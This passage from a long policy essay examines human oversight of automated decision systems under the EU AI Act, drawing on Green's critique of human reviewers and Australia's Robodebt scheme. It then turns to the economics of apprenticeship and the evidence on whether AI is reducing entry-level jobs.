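| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Each score comes with the share of past borrowers at that level who defaulted |
| 4(d) | Ignore, override or reverse the output | A loan officer can approve an applicant with a poor score |
| 4(e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Staff can halt automatic refusals if a data feed fails |

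A fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

Clause 4(b) helps supervisors stay aware of automation bias, but people who know about the bias can still show it. Green cites a review that found the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

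Some providers may also struggle to explain their own systems. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment software built on another company's language model. The provider of such software may be unable to get the technical information it needs from that company, and the employer then has less information to use when supervising the software.

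Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The most important for supervisors, in the second paragraph, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not define these words. At the bank, a suitable supervisor might be a loan officer who knows lending, has taken a course on the scoring system, can overrule it, and has enough time and her manager's backing to do so.

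The other paragraphs cover use of the system more generally. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, check that the data it controls are relevant and representative, and monitor how the system runs. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must keep logs for at least six months, tell workers before it uses such a system on them, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must also register their use, and police must follow special rules for biometric searches.

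Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, but this concession does not cover the duty to assign competent people. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The chart does not show whether the person who has the job could recognise a bad refusal.

### Credit scoring is on the list, but investment advice is not

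In finance, the Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The list does not mention investment advice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat buying securities and trading on borrowed money as non-essential services, so a system that assesses customers' creditworthiness only for those purposes is not high-risk. Software that assesses whether a product suits a customer also falls outside the credit category, as long as it is not used to help judge creditworthiness.

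Under this reading, the invented advice firm would not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 when it recommends a portfolio, but it would if it also scored clients for mortgages, for that scoring. It is less clear whether the Articles apply to pension advice. The draft's insurance category excludes insurance-based investment products but includes personal pension products that can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. However, the category covers risk assessment and pricing, and advising someone how to invest a pension is not obviously either.

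The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

Under the AI Act, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Article 22 of the GDPR is different because a human's involvement can determine whether the rule applies, which gives organisations a reason to add someone who does very little. Human involvement can still help to show that a system is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk category because it does only narrow or preparatory work, but systems that profile people, such as credit scoring systems, cannot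 use this exemption.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how governments should supervise algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed the decision-maker's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can supervise algorithms, an assumption policymakers have rarely tested.

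He finds that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and their overrides were often harsher when the defendant was Black. Giving people the power to override a system therefore does not ensure that they will use it well.

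The EDPS reached similar conclusions in its 2025 paper, which lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about technology, people and how they interact. These include that a system will hand over control when a case is unusual, that explanations make errors easier to spot, and that operators have real authority to object. In Poland, job centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

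The list also includes the assumption that supervisors will have the right intentions. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals. Those who received AI recommendations on hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, a problem that expertise alone would not have solved.

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if a score may change one, the judge's discretion does not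 remove concerns about its accuracy.

Green understates what people can do. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which child welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most simple mistakes. But he is right to conclude, more modestly, that a government that relies on reviewers to make a system safe should have evidence that they catch the errors that matter.

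### Blame without control

Reviewers can also take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer shields the organisation and the system from blame much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

Suppose the bank gives a loan officer 90 seconds to review each refusal and does not show her the letters applicants send with their forms. One applicant explained in his letter that the debt on his record belonged to someone with the same name. The officer never sees the letter, so she cannot find the mistake, and she confirms the refusal. When the applicant complains, the bank truthfully replies that a member of staff reviewed his case.

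Real cases are usually less clear-cut. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully. But the chief had himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the officers had not chosen to buy it.

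The AI Act could reduce this problem or make it worse. A supervisor could cite Article 26 to show that her employer failed to give her the time and authority she needed. But according to the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if a system causes harm, it will also matter how closely she followed the provider's instructions. So a provider could protect itself with a manual that tells her to check everything.

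### Testing the supervision before anyone relies on it

Green would require an institution to justify an algorithm before using it. The institution would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since he would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the algorithm is. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It can rely mostly on the algorithm if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, they should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

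If an institution wants people and software to work together, Green proposes that it test the combination first with members of the public, because this is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The institution would publish its findings, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. After launch, the institution would keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

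This would be slow, and many small agencies could not afford it for every tool. But for a system that decides thousands of benefit claims, the cost is probably small compared with the harm it might prevent. It would also weaken premise 1, although experts would still have to decide which claims the system should have approved.

### What Australia lost when officers stopped checking

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes human checks. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on it in 2023. The welfare agency had long compared benefit claimants' reported earnings with their tax records. When the figures differed, officers investigated selected cases and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, software compared the records and asked claimants to explain any differences themselves. If they did not reply or could not provide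 enough evidence, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software divides her annual income of A$13,000 evenly across all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 for each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight. It bills her for A$2,600, though she owes nothing.

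An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once. Instead, she had to find payslips that might be several years old, and the first letters did not give the phone number of the team that could help her. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", and heard evidence about people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

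The EDPS draws a different lesson from the scheme, reporting that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debts but many processed them without a proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices. More conscientious reviewers would have helped some people, but averaging was itself unlawful when nothing else supported the debt, so an officer who only checked the software's arithmetic would have approved the student's debt too. Government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, but as at Schwab, the organisation did not act on what its own people knew.

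The old checks protected claimants because officers collected evidence that the tax records lacked. Green's criticism applies much more to a reviewer who looks at the same data as the software and has to decide whether to agree.

### Why people should still be able to reach a human

Human review is easiest to defend when the person affected by a decision disputes it. Suppose a bank refuses 2,000 mortgage applicants a year, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who reads every refusal will find an error in at most one file in 20. If only half of the wrongly refused applicants and a tenth of the others ask for a review, she gets 240 cases, of which 50, or about one in five, are errors. Each applicant can also tell her where to look, which makes her task much easier than monitoring mostly correct outputs.

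The other 50 never ask for human intervention. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. This is a good reason for the bank to audit some of the refusals that nobody contests, rather than rely on complaints alone.

Human review is also valuable when a case is unusual. A self-employed plumber may have earned almost nothing for a year because he was caring for his dying wife, but now be fully booked again. In the score, that year counts as a sign of unstable income. A loan officer can see why it is unlikely to happen again, even if the bank has no rule for such a case. But if she can depart from the score, she can also favour applicants she likes, so the bank still needs to check her decisions.

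Some philosophers and lawyers argue that dignity entitles a person to a hearing from someone who can understand her reasons and answer for the result, even if software would be right more often. Studies showing that reviewers miss errors do not refute this view. But a reviewer who clicks "confirm" without reading gives the applicant no hearing, so on this view a few serious reviews are better than thousands of unread approvals.

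### No rule for keeping supervisors competent

Suppose in December 2027 the bank assigns five loan officers to supervise its mortgage scores. Each assessed thousands of applications by hand before the software arrived, so they have the competence Article 26 requires. Ten years later, three have retired and the other two have spent the decade mostly approving scores. The replacements have taken the course on the system and can overrule it, but none has ever assessed an application by hand.

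On a strict reading, the bank may be breaking the law, since supervisors must have the necessary competence for as long as they do the job. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how an organisation should maintain that competence. Neither requires staff to practise a minimum amount, take regular tests or judge a share of cases without the score. Other rules do require pilots and nuclear reactor operators to keep practising. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The European Commission plans further guidelines on deployers' duties, which could fill this gap.

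Much of the law's effect depends on how the authorities check compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether supervision works. On a checklist, the bank would look the same in both years, with five names, five training certificates and five people allowed to override the system. A test with realistic errors could show whether the newer supervisors miss more of them. Green's tests before launch have a similar limitation to checklists, because the people they measure may have learned the work before it was automated.

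More training would not necessarily solve the problem. Most of the training that the EDPS recommends is about the system, including how it works, how it has failed and how to override it. The EDPS also says that supervisors may need expertise in the field itself, as with credit scores for mortgages, but a course on the software does not teach them how to judge a borrower.

The duty in Article 26 also applies to each deployer separately. A bank can meet it by hiring an experienced loan officer from a competitor, and the article does not oblige either bank to train a new one. If every bank does this, they can all comply for years while the number of people who know how to do the job falls.

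## How entry-level work pays for training

A bank that hires an experienced loan officer from a competitor gets skills that somebody else paid for. In many professions, juniors bear much of the cost of their own training by doing routine work for less than it is worth. As Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out, early work is valuable both for what it produces and for what it teaches. But routine tasks might pay for a junior's training without teaching her much, which matters for premise 3.

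### One valuation, built by hand

Suppose an advisory firm asks a junior analyst to value a regional lift maker that a client wants to buy. The latest accounts show €2.4 million in cash for the year, and she expects the same next year. Sales have grown by 4 per cent a year, and investors require a return of 9 per cent, so she values the company at €2.4 million / (0.09 − 0.04), or €48 million.

Her manager goes through it with her and stops at the €2.4 million. The figure was €1.9 million the year before, and lift makers rarely improve that fast. They read the notes to the accounts and find that a housing association paid €400,000 in advance for maintenance. Without that payment the company is worth €40 million. The manager also remembers that a safety rule made local landlords replace their old lifts, and that most of them have now done so. He would assume growth of 3 per cent, which brings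 the value down to €33 million.

The client pays for the €33 million figure, but the analyst also learned from the work. Six months later, she values a chain of bakeries, notices a jump in cash and finds that the company has delayed paying its flour suppliers. Nobody had told her about suppliers, but she had learned to distrust an unusually good year, and roughly how good a year has to be before it needs checking.

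Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone who has it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that apprentices pick up rules that even the master doesn't know he is following. The manager could put "look for advance payments" on a checklist, and probably should, but he would find it harder to write down why €2.4 million looked wrong to him before he had read the notes. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) makes the same distinction in investment banking. Filling in a financial model is mostly standard procedure, but choosing the right model and spotting what the procedure misses take judgement.

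Ide cites a 2026 study by Emanuel and co-authors, who used office closures and return-to-office orders at a large American company to measure how sitting with experienced colleagues affected young software engineers. The young engineers got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other companies were more likely to hire them away. The study supports the idea that juniors learn from colleagues, but it doesn't show that they need routine work to do so.

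### Trainees who mostly watch

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent time with trainee surgeons in American teaching hospitals and published his findings in 2019. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so the trainee assists throughout and gradually takes over more of the operation. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do nearly everything from a console, without the trainee's help. Beane found that trainees in robotic operations mostly watched and got only short turns at the controls, even though the hospitals still meant to train them.

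A few trainees became good at robotic surgery anyway, through what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialised early, which weakened their general training, practised on simulators, studied recordings and operated with little supervision. Their success counts against a strict reading of premise 3, because it shows that people can learn without the usual training. But few managed it, and operating with little supervision may put patients at risk.

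Beane sees the same pattern in offices. He describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank where junior analysts pulled reports from a computer system and passed them to senior colleagues to interpret. If the lift maker's analyst worked like this, she would hand over the €48 million figure and never hear why her manager changed it. Fieldwork like this can show how trainees are sidelined, but not how often it happens.

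### Becker's problem and the apprenticeship bargain

Training juniors is expensive even before they start work. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), a column for lawyers, puts the cost of one law firm's student recruitment at nearly $500,000 a year in lawyers' time and expenses.

The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why firms are reluctant to pay for such training. Suppose the advisory firm spends €100,000 teaching the analyst to produce work worth €100,000 a year. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her a salary close to €100,000. If the firm matches the offer, it never recovers its money, and if it doesn't, she leaves. Firms therefore have little reason to pay for general skills, meaning those equally useful to other employers.

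Becker argued that the trainee should pay, since she gets the benefit. But she probably has no savings, and a bank can't repossess what she has learned if she fails to repay a loan. The bank would also struggle to check whether the firm had taught her anything.

Under the apprenticeship bargain, juniors do routine work cheaply in return for training, instead of paying for it with money. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, according to *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent. For 2,000 hours a year, that comes to at least $800,000. The firm loses some of this money through vague instructions, overworked memos and bills that partners have to reduce, according to Slaw.

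The timing of training matters too. If the firm taught the analyst everything in her first month, she could leave in the second. Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, showed that the most profitable plan for the trainer is to teach the trainee some things free at first, because she can't yet pay for them, and then teach her the rest gradually. Throughout the training, what she has left to learn must be valuable enough to keep her from leaving.

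### How long the trainee has to work

A simplified version of their model shows how long this takes. It measures a person's knowledge by how much they can produce in a year. A fully trained expert produces X, and the trainee produces K(t) at time t. Training lasts T years, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The trainee works unpaid until time T and earns X a year from then on. In practice, trainees are usually paid, but less than they produce.

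If she leaves at time t, she earns K(t) a year for ever, which is worth K(t)/r. If she stays, she can look forward to X a year starting in T − t years, which is worth (X/r) · e^(−r(T−t)) today. The trainer can keep teaching her as long as leaving is never worth more than staying. At the limit the two are equal:

K(t) = X · e^(−r(T−t))

Her output grows at the rate r, and the trainer discounts it at the same rate, so each year of training is worth the same to the trainer at the outset, X · e^(−rT). Over T years the trainer earns:

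profit = T · X · e^(−rT)

A longer training period gives the trainer more years of labour, but the trainee starts with less knowledge and so produces less. The trainer's profit is highest when its derivative, X · e^(−rT) · (1 − rT), is zero, which happens at T = 1/r. The trainee then starts at an output of X/e, about 37 per cent of an expert's.

If X is €100,000 and r is 20 per cent, training lasts five years. The trainee produces work at a rate of €37,000 a year on her first day, €55,000 after two years and €82,000 after four. The trainer's profit, discounted to the start of training, is €184,000.

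The model's durations are not realistic predictions, since training would last 20 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent. They also reflect what suits the trainer, because the model puts no limit on how fast the trainee could learn. If the trainer only had to recover €100,000, training in the first example could end after about 16 months.

### When software does the junior's work for nothing

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI that does junior work. Their result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make it collapse.

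The simplified model gives the same threshold, although the formulas here are a reconstruction and not the paper's own. Suppose software does work worth A a year for nothing. A trainee who can't do better has no labour to pay with, so the trainer has to start her at A or higher. If X/A is above e, she would have started above A anyway, and nothing changes. Otherwise she starts at exactly A, which means:

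T = ln(X/A)/r and profit = A · ln(X/A)/r

With X at €100,000 and r at 20 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Software's level A | X/A | Length of training | Trainer's profit | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 3.3 | 5 years | €184,000 | None |
| €50,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | €173,000 | 6% lower |
| €83,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | €76,000 | 59% lower |

The firm loses little at first and then a lot. Whether it still takes trainees depends on costs the model leaves out. If recruiting and supervising each trainee costs €100,000, training still pays at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.2.

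AI can also make experts more productive, which raises X. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) reports that Rayo sees a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. If the software's level is €83,000 but experts who use it produce €250,000 a year instead of €100,000, the ratio is 3, training again lasts five years, and the trainer's profit rises to €460,000. Even if experts produced only €130,000, the profit would return to about €184,000, with training lasting just over two years. So the bargain is safe when the ratio is above e, but it doesn't necessarily fail when the ratio is lower.

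The threshold also depends on what clients will pay for. In the reconstruction, the trainer receives the full value of what the trainee produces, which makes sense if someone has to run the software and sign the work. But if clients can get work worth A from the software on their own, they will pay a person only for the difference. A fully trained expert can then sell only X − A, and the same steps give a profit of (X − A)/(e · r). There is then no safe zone, because any A above zero lowers the profit. The profit is 30 per cent lower when A is €30,000 and 50 per cent lower when A is €50,000.

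An audit opinion that needs a qualified person's signature is closer to the first case, and a summary of a lease is closer to the second. To work out its own ratio, a firm would have to compare the output of trained staff using AI with the output of AI alone, which few firms are likely to have measured.

### Who learns from whom

In Ide's model, automation could damage training even if every junior keeps a job. Suppose there are twelve juniors and each expert needs three, so the four best experts take all twelve. Software then takes over a third of the junior work, so each expert needs only two, and the juniors spread across the six best experts. Output rises at once because two more teams are working and the software does its tasks better than the juniors did.

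But four of the juniors now learn from the fifth and sixth best experts. In the model, a junior becomes exactly as good as her mentor, so these four will later pass on weaker methods to juniors of their own. The best methods spread more slowly, and the economy grows more slowly:

growth factor = (juniors per expert)^θ

The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, is higher when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical illustration, which is not a forecast, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of juniors per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth falls from 30 per cent to 10 per cent per period of roughly a decade. Because output first jumps by 68 per cent, the economy takes about three decades to fall behind one that never automated.

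A junior who has no savings and can't borrow can't pay to stay with the best expert, even when both would gain. Suppose she would earn €200,000 more over her career if she trained with the best expert instead of the sixth best, while replacing her with software would save the best expert €50,000. If she could pay €60,000 for the place, both would be better off. But her wage can't go below zero, so she can offer only her labour, which the software has made less valuable.

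Ide thinks this helps explain why the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6 per cent of applicants. If juniors could bid for places, the price would rise until fewer applied. He acknowledges that the rate must also be low partly because McKinsey selects the most able applicants.

Automation can also increase the number of juniors trained if it saves the experts time. An expert who has less junior work to check might run two teams of two juniors instead of one team of three, and so train four people instead of three. In an extension of the model, Ide finds that this effect is too weak to make up for the smaller teams if the software is barely better than the juniors, or if the time an expert needs for each project still depends mainly on the tasks that people do. He considers the early evidence on generative AI more consistent with fewer places under the best experts. Supervisors who have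 to read an AI agent's long logs may not save much time.

Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of technology moving juniors from one mentor to another. Press reports describe graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but this could have other causes. There is better evidence from weak job markets. Ide cites a 2006 study in which Paul Oyer found that economists who looked for their first job in a bad year started at lower-ranked institutions, and that this had a lasting effect on their research output. Where people start evidently matters, but mentors may not be the only reason, since a university department offers young economists other advantages too.

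### Which routine tasks teach

Juniors learn most from a task when they have to make a choice that could be wrong and soon get feedback from someone more knowledgeable. The table gives rough judgements for four common tasks.

| Task | What the employer can sell | What the junior can learn | When it stops teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst values a company and a manager corrects it | A price to negotiate from | Which figures deserve a second look | Late, because companies differ |
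| An auditor matches invoices to payments | Evidence that the sales took place | What an ordinary invoice looks like | After a few hundred, apart from the odd ones |
| A lawyer reads leases before a property sale | A list of risky clauses | Which clauses would worry a buyer | After a few dozen, if someone discusses the list with her |
| Any junior reformats slides | A tidy presentation | The firm's house style | Almost at once |

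A new lawyer who reads 500 leases might learn most of what she can from the first 50. Her work on the other 450 mostly pays for her training. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models how apprentices pay for training through work. In the contract that is best for the employer, apprentices work inefficiently hard for little or no pay, and some of their tasks may be unrelated to what they are learning.

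Employers may also teach slowly on purpose. In the model in *Working to learn* (Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2021), novices can learn only by working, yet masters can still hold them back. The years juniors spend on routine work are therefore a poor measure of how much of it they need for training.

Software that read the last 450 leases might not harm the lawyer's education. In another extension of his model, Ide finds that automating tasks that teach nothing raises output without weakening the transfer of skill. But the firm would still lose the income from those leases, and might then hire fewer juniors to read the first 50.

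It is also hard to tell in advance which leases are safe to take away from junior lawyers. A lawyer doesn't know which lease contains an unusual clause until someone has read it, and an auditor recognises a strange invoice because she has seen hundreds of ordinary ones. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on the remaining work depends on whether removing tasks raises or lowers the expertise that work requires. If software takes only the easy leases, the requirement rises, because first-year lawyers have to start on the difficult ones that third-year lawyers used to handle.

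New technology can also create junior work. Ide gives the example of the spreadsheet, which took over arithmetic from clerks but gave junior analysts data to clean and formulas to check. Some of that work probably taught them more about a company than adding up columns had.

All this supports a weaker version of premise 3. People seem to learn judgement from real cases and from colleagues who correct them, and most get both in entry-level jobs. But much of the work in those jobs teaches little. Like Catalini and colleagues' equation, Ide's model can't prove that the rest of it is indispensable, because its basic version assumes that novices learn only by working with an expert.

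### Other ways to pay

If routine work mainly serves to pay for training, someone else could fund that training instead. According to Kellogg Insight, Rayo favours better schooling, so that graduates start work already able to do more than the AI does alone. He would teach general principles that apply to many kinds of work. Silicon Continent adds that students should practise judging what AI can and can't do.

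Universities could teach a good part of what the analyst learned. A lecturer could set the lift maker's accounts as an exercise, including the advance payment, and go through each student's answers with them. At an hour per student, a class of 100 takes 100 hours, and the lecturer has to know the trade as well as the manager does. Medical schools teach in a similar way, but at great expense. Schooling also moves the cost from the firm's clients to the student or the taxpayer.

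A bank can't repossess a skill, but governments can solve this problem by guaranteeing student loans. Lending for training inside a firm is harder because the lender can't see whether the manager explains his corrections or just makes them. Kellogg Insight mentions another option, in which the trainee repays the firm by working for lower pay for some years after her training. The firm would then need a contract that makes it hard for her to leave, which might leave her stuck with a bad employer.

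With subsidies, the trainee would still be free to leave the firm. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement, according to Silicon Continent. In the example with a ratio of 1.2, the firm earned €76,000 from a trainee who cost €100,000, so a subsidy of €24,000 would let it break even. But a firm could take the money and have the junior forward the software's valuations without checking them. Ide suggests supporting junior positions that come with good mentors, which would be a better use of the money if officials could identify such positions.

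Limits on how employers treat trainees can backfire. In 2003 the body that accredits American medical training capped hospital trainees' work at an average of 80 hours a week. Rayo's model predicts that hospitals will respond by lengthening the training, and some have, according to an earlier article in Kellogg Insight. He recommends limiting both the hours and the length of training.

Firms in the same industry could also share the cost of training, as Silicon Continent proposes. It would then matter less if the analyst moved to another firm in the group. Firms outside the group could still hire her without having contributed, unless the government made every firm in the industry pay.

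## Whether entry-level work is disappearing

People who worry that AI is taking entry-level work may mean that employers offer fewer junior jobs, or that they offer as many jobs but with different tasks. Or they may mean that juniors keep the same jobs and tasks but get less practice, because software does the parts that require thought. Premise 4 is true if juniors lose either the jobs or the practice, so a change in tasks supports it only if the new tasks teach less than the old ones did.

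Suppose the firm that valued the lift maker used to take on ten junior analysts a year, who built valuations by hand.

| What changes | At the firm | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | It takes on six analysts a year | Payrolls and hiring records |
| Different tasks | It takes on ten, who phone clients and check the software's sources | Job adverts and surveys of what staff do |
| Less practice | It takes on ten, who still hand in valuations but let the software choose every figure | Tests of what analysts can do without the software |

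Most of the research counts jobs, so it can't show a loss of practice.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The most widely discussed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025 and revised in August 2026, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups ranked by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI systems can do or are used for.

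Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 1,000 young people who worked in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 890 at the end. There would have been 1,100 if employment in those occupations had grown as fast as in the others. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is the shortfall of 210 as a share of 1,100. Only about half of that shortfall is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that did not happen.

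Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

The gap comes from hiring, not from dismissals of young staff. Young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much where AI exposure is highest as where it is lowest. The gap therefore mainly affects people who would have started their training in these years.

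Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure of automation, and the effect was weaker for older workers. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because a general downturn would not obviously produce this pattern.

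### What the authors are unsure about

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and part of the trend began before ChatGPT was released. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain. But the most exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and kept losing ground for more than three years. A return to normal would not explain that later decline.

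Adjusting for education changes the result more. Young people's employment grew by 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points less after the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. If the market for graduates got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of that effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, the gap is 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

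The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. It was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP data over the same period. ADP's sample has few very small firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside it. However, the gaps are similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services combined, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the sources is in education, health and public administration.

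### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) collected 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, the share of new hires who are junior has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work is to blame for much of this decline.

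AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants are among the most exposed to both, and electricians and caretakers are among the least. A researcher who looks only at AI will therefore attribute any effect of remote work to AI. When Lambert and Schindler analysed the two separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

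Remote work could plausibly hurt juniors, because managers find it harder to supervise people they rarely see, and juniors overhear less and get fewer corrections. Lambert and Schindler found that firms that offered remote or hybrid work in their job adverts in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied to Lambert and Schindler in their August revision. When they adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors.

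They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job adverts, and identify junior workers partly by role, while the payroll study identifies them by age. Both sources have gaps, since many people have no online profile and ADP's sample leans towards large firms, so neither side is clearly right.

The timing partly supports Lambert and Schindler. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. But he doesn't treat the two causes as strict alternatives. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces of routine work that a machine could read. For example, an analyst who receives instructions by email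 and sends back a spreadsheet already works in a form that software can take over.

Which explanation is right matters for the argument. If remote work is the main cause, premise 4 identifies the wrong cause, although the supply of future supervisors still shrinks. The problem would also be easier to fix. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because firms can learn to supervise and train juniors who are partly at home. If software does the work for less, better management won't give firms a reason to hire juniors to do it.

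### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If young people were losing their route into good jobs, more of them might be out of work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They concentrated on June, July and August 2026 because young graduates' unemployment is normally highest in summer and AI may only now be common enough at work to affect them.

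Unemployment among these graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment is linked to how far an occupation allows remote work.

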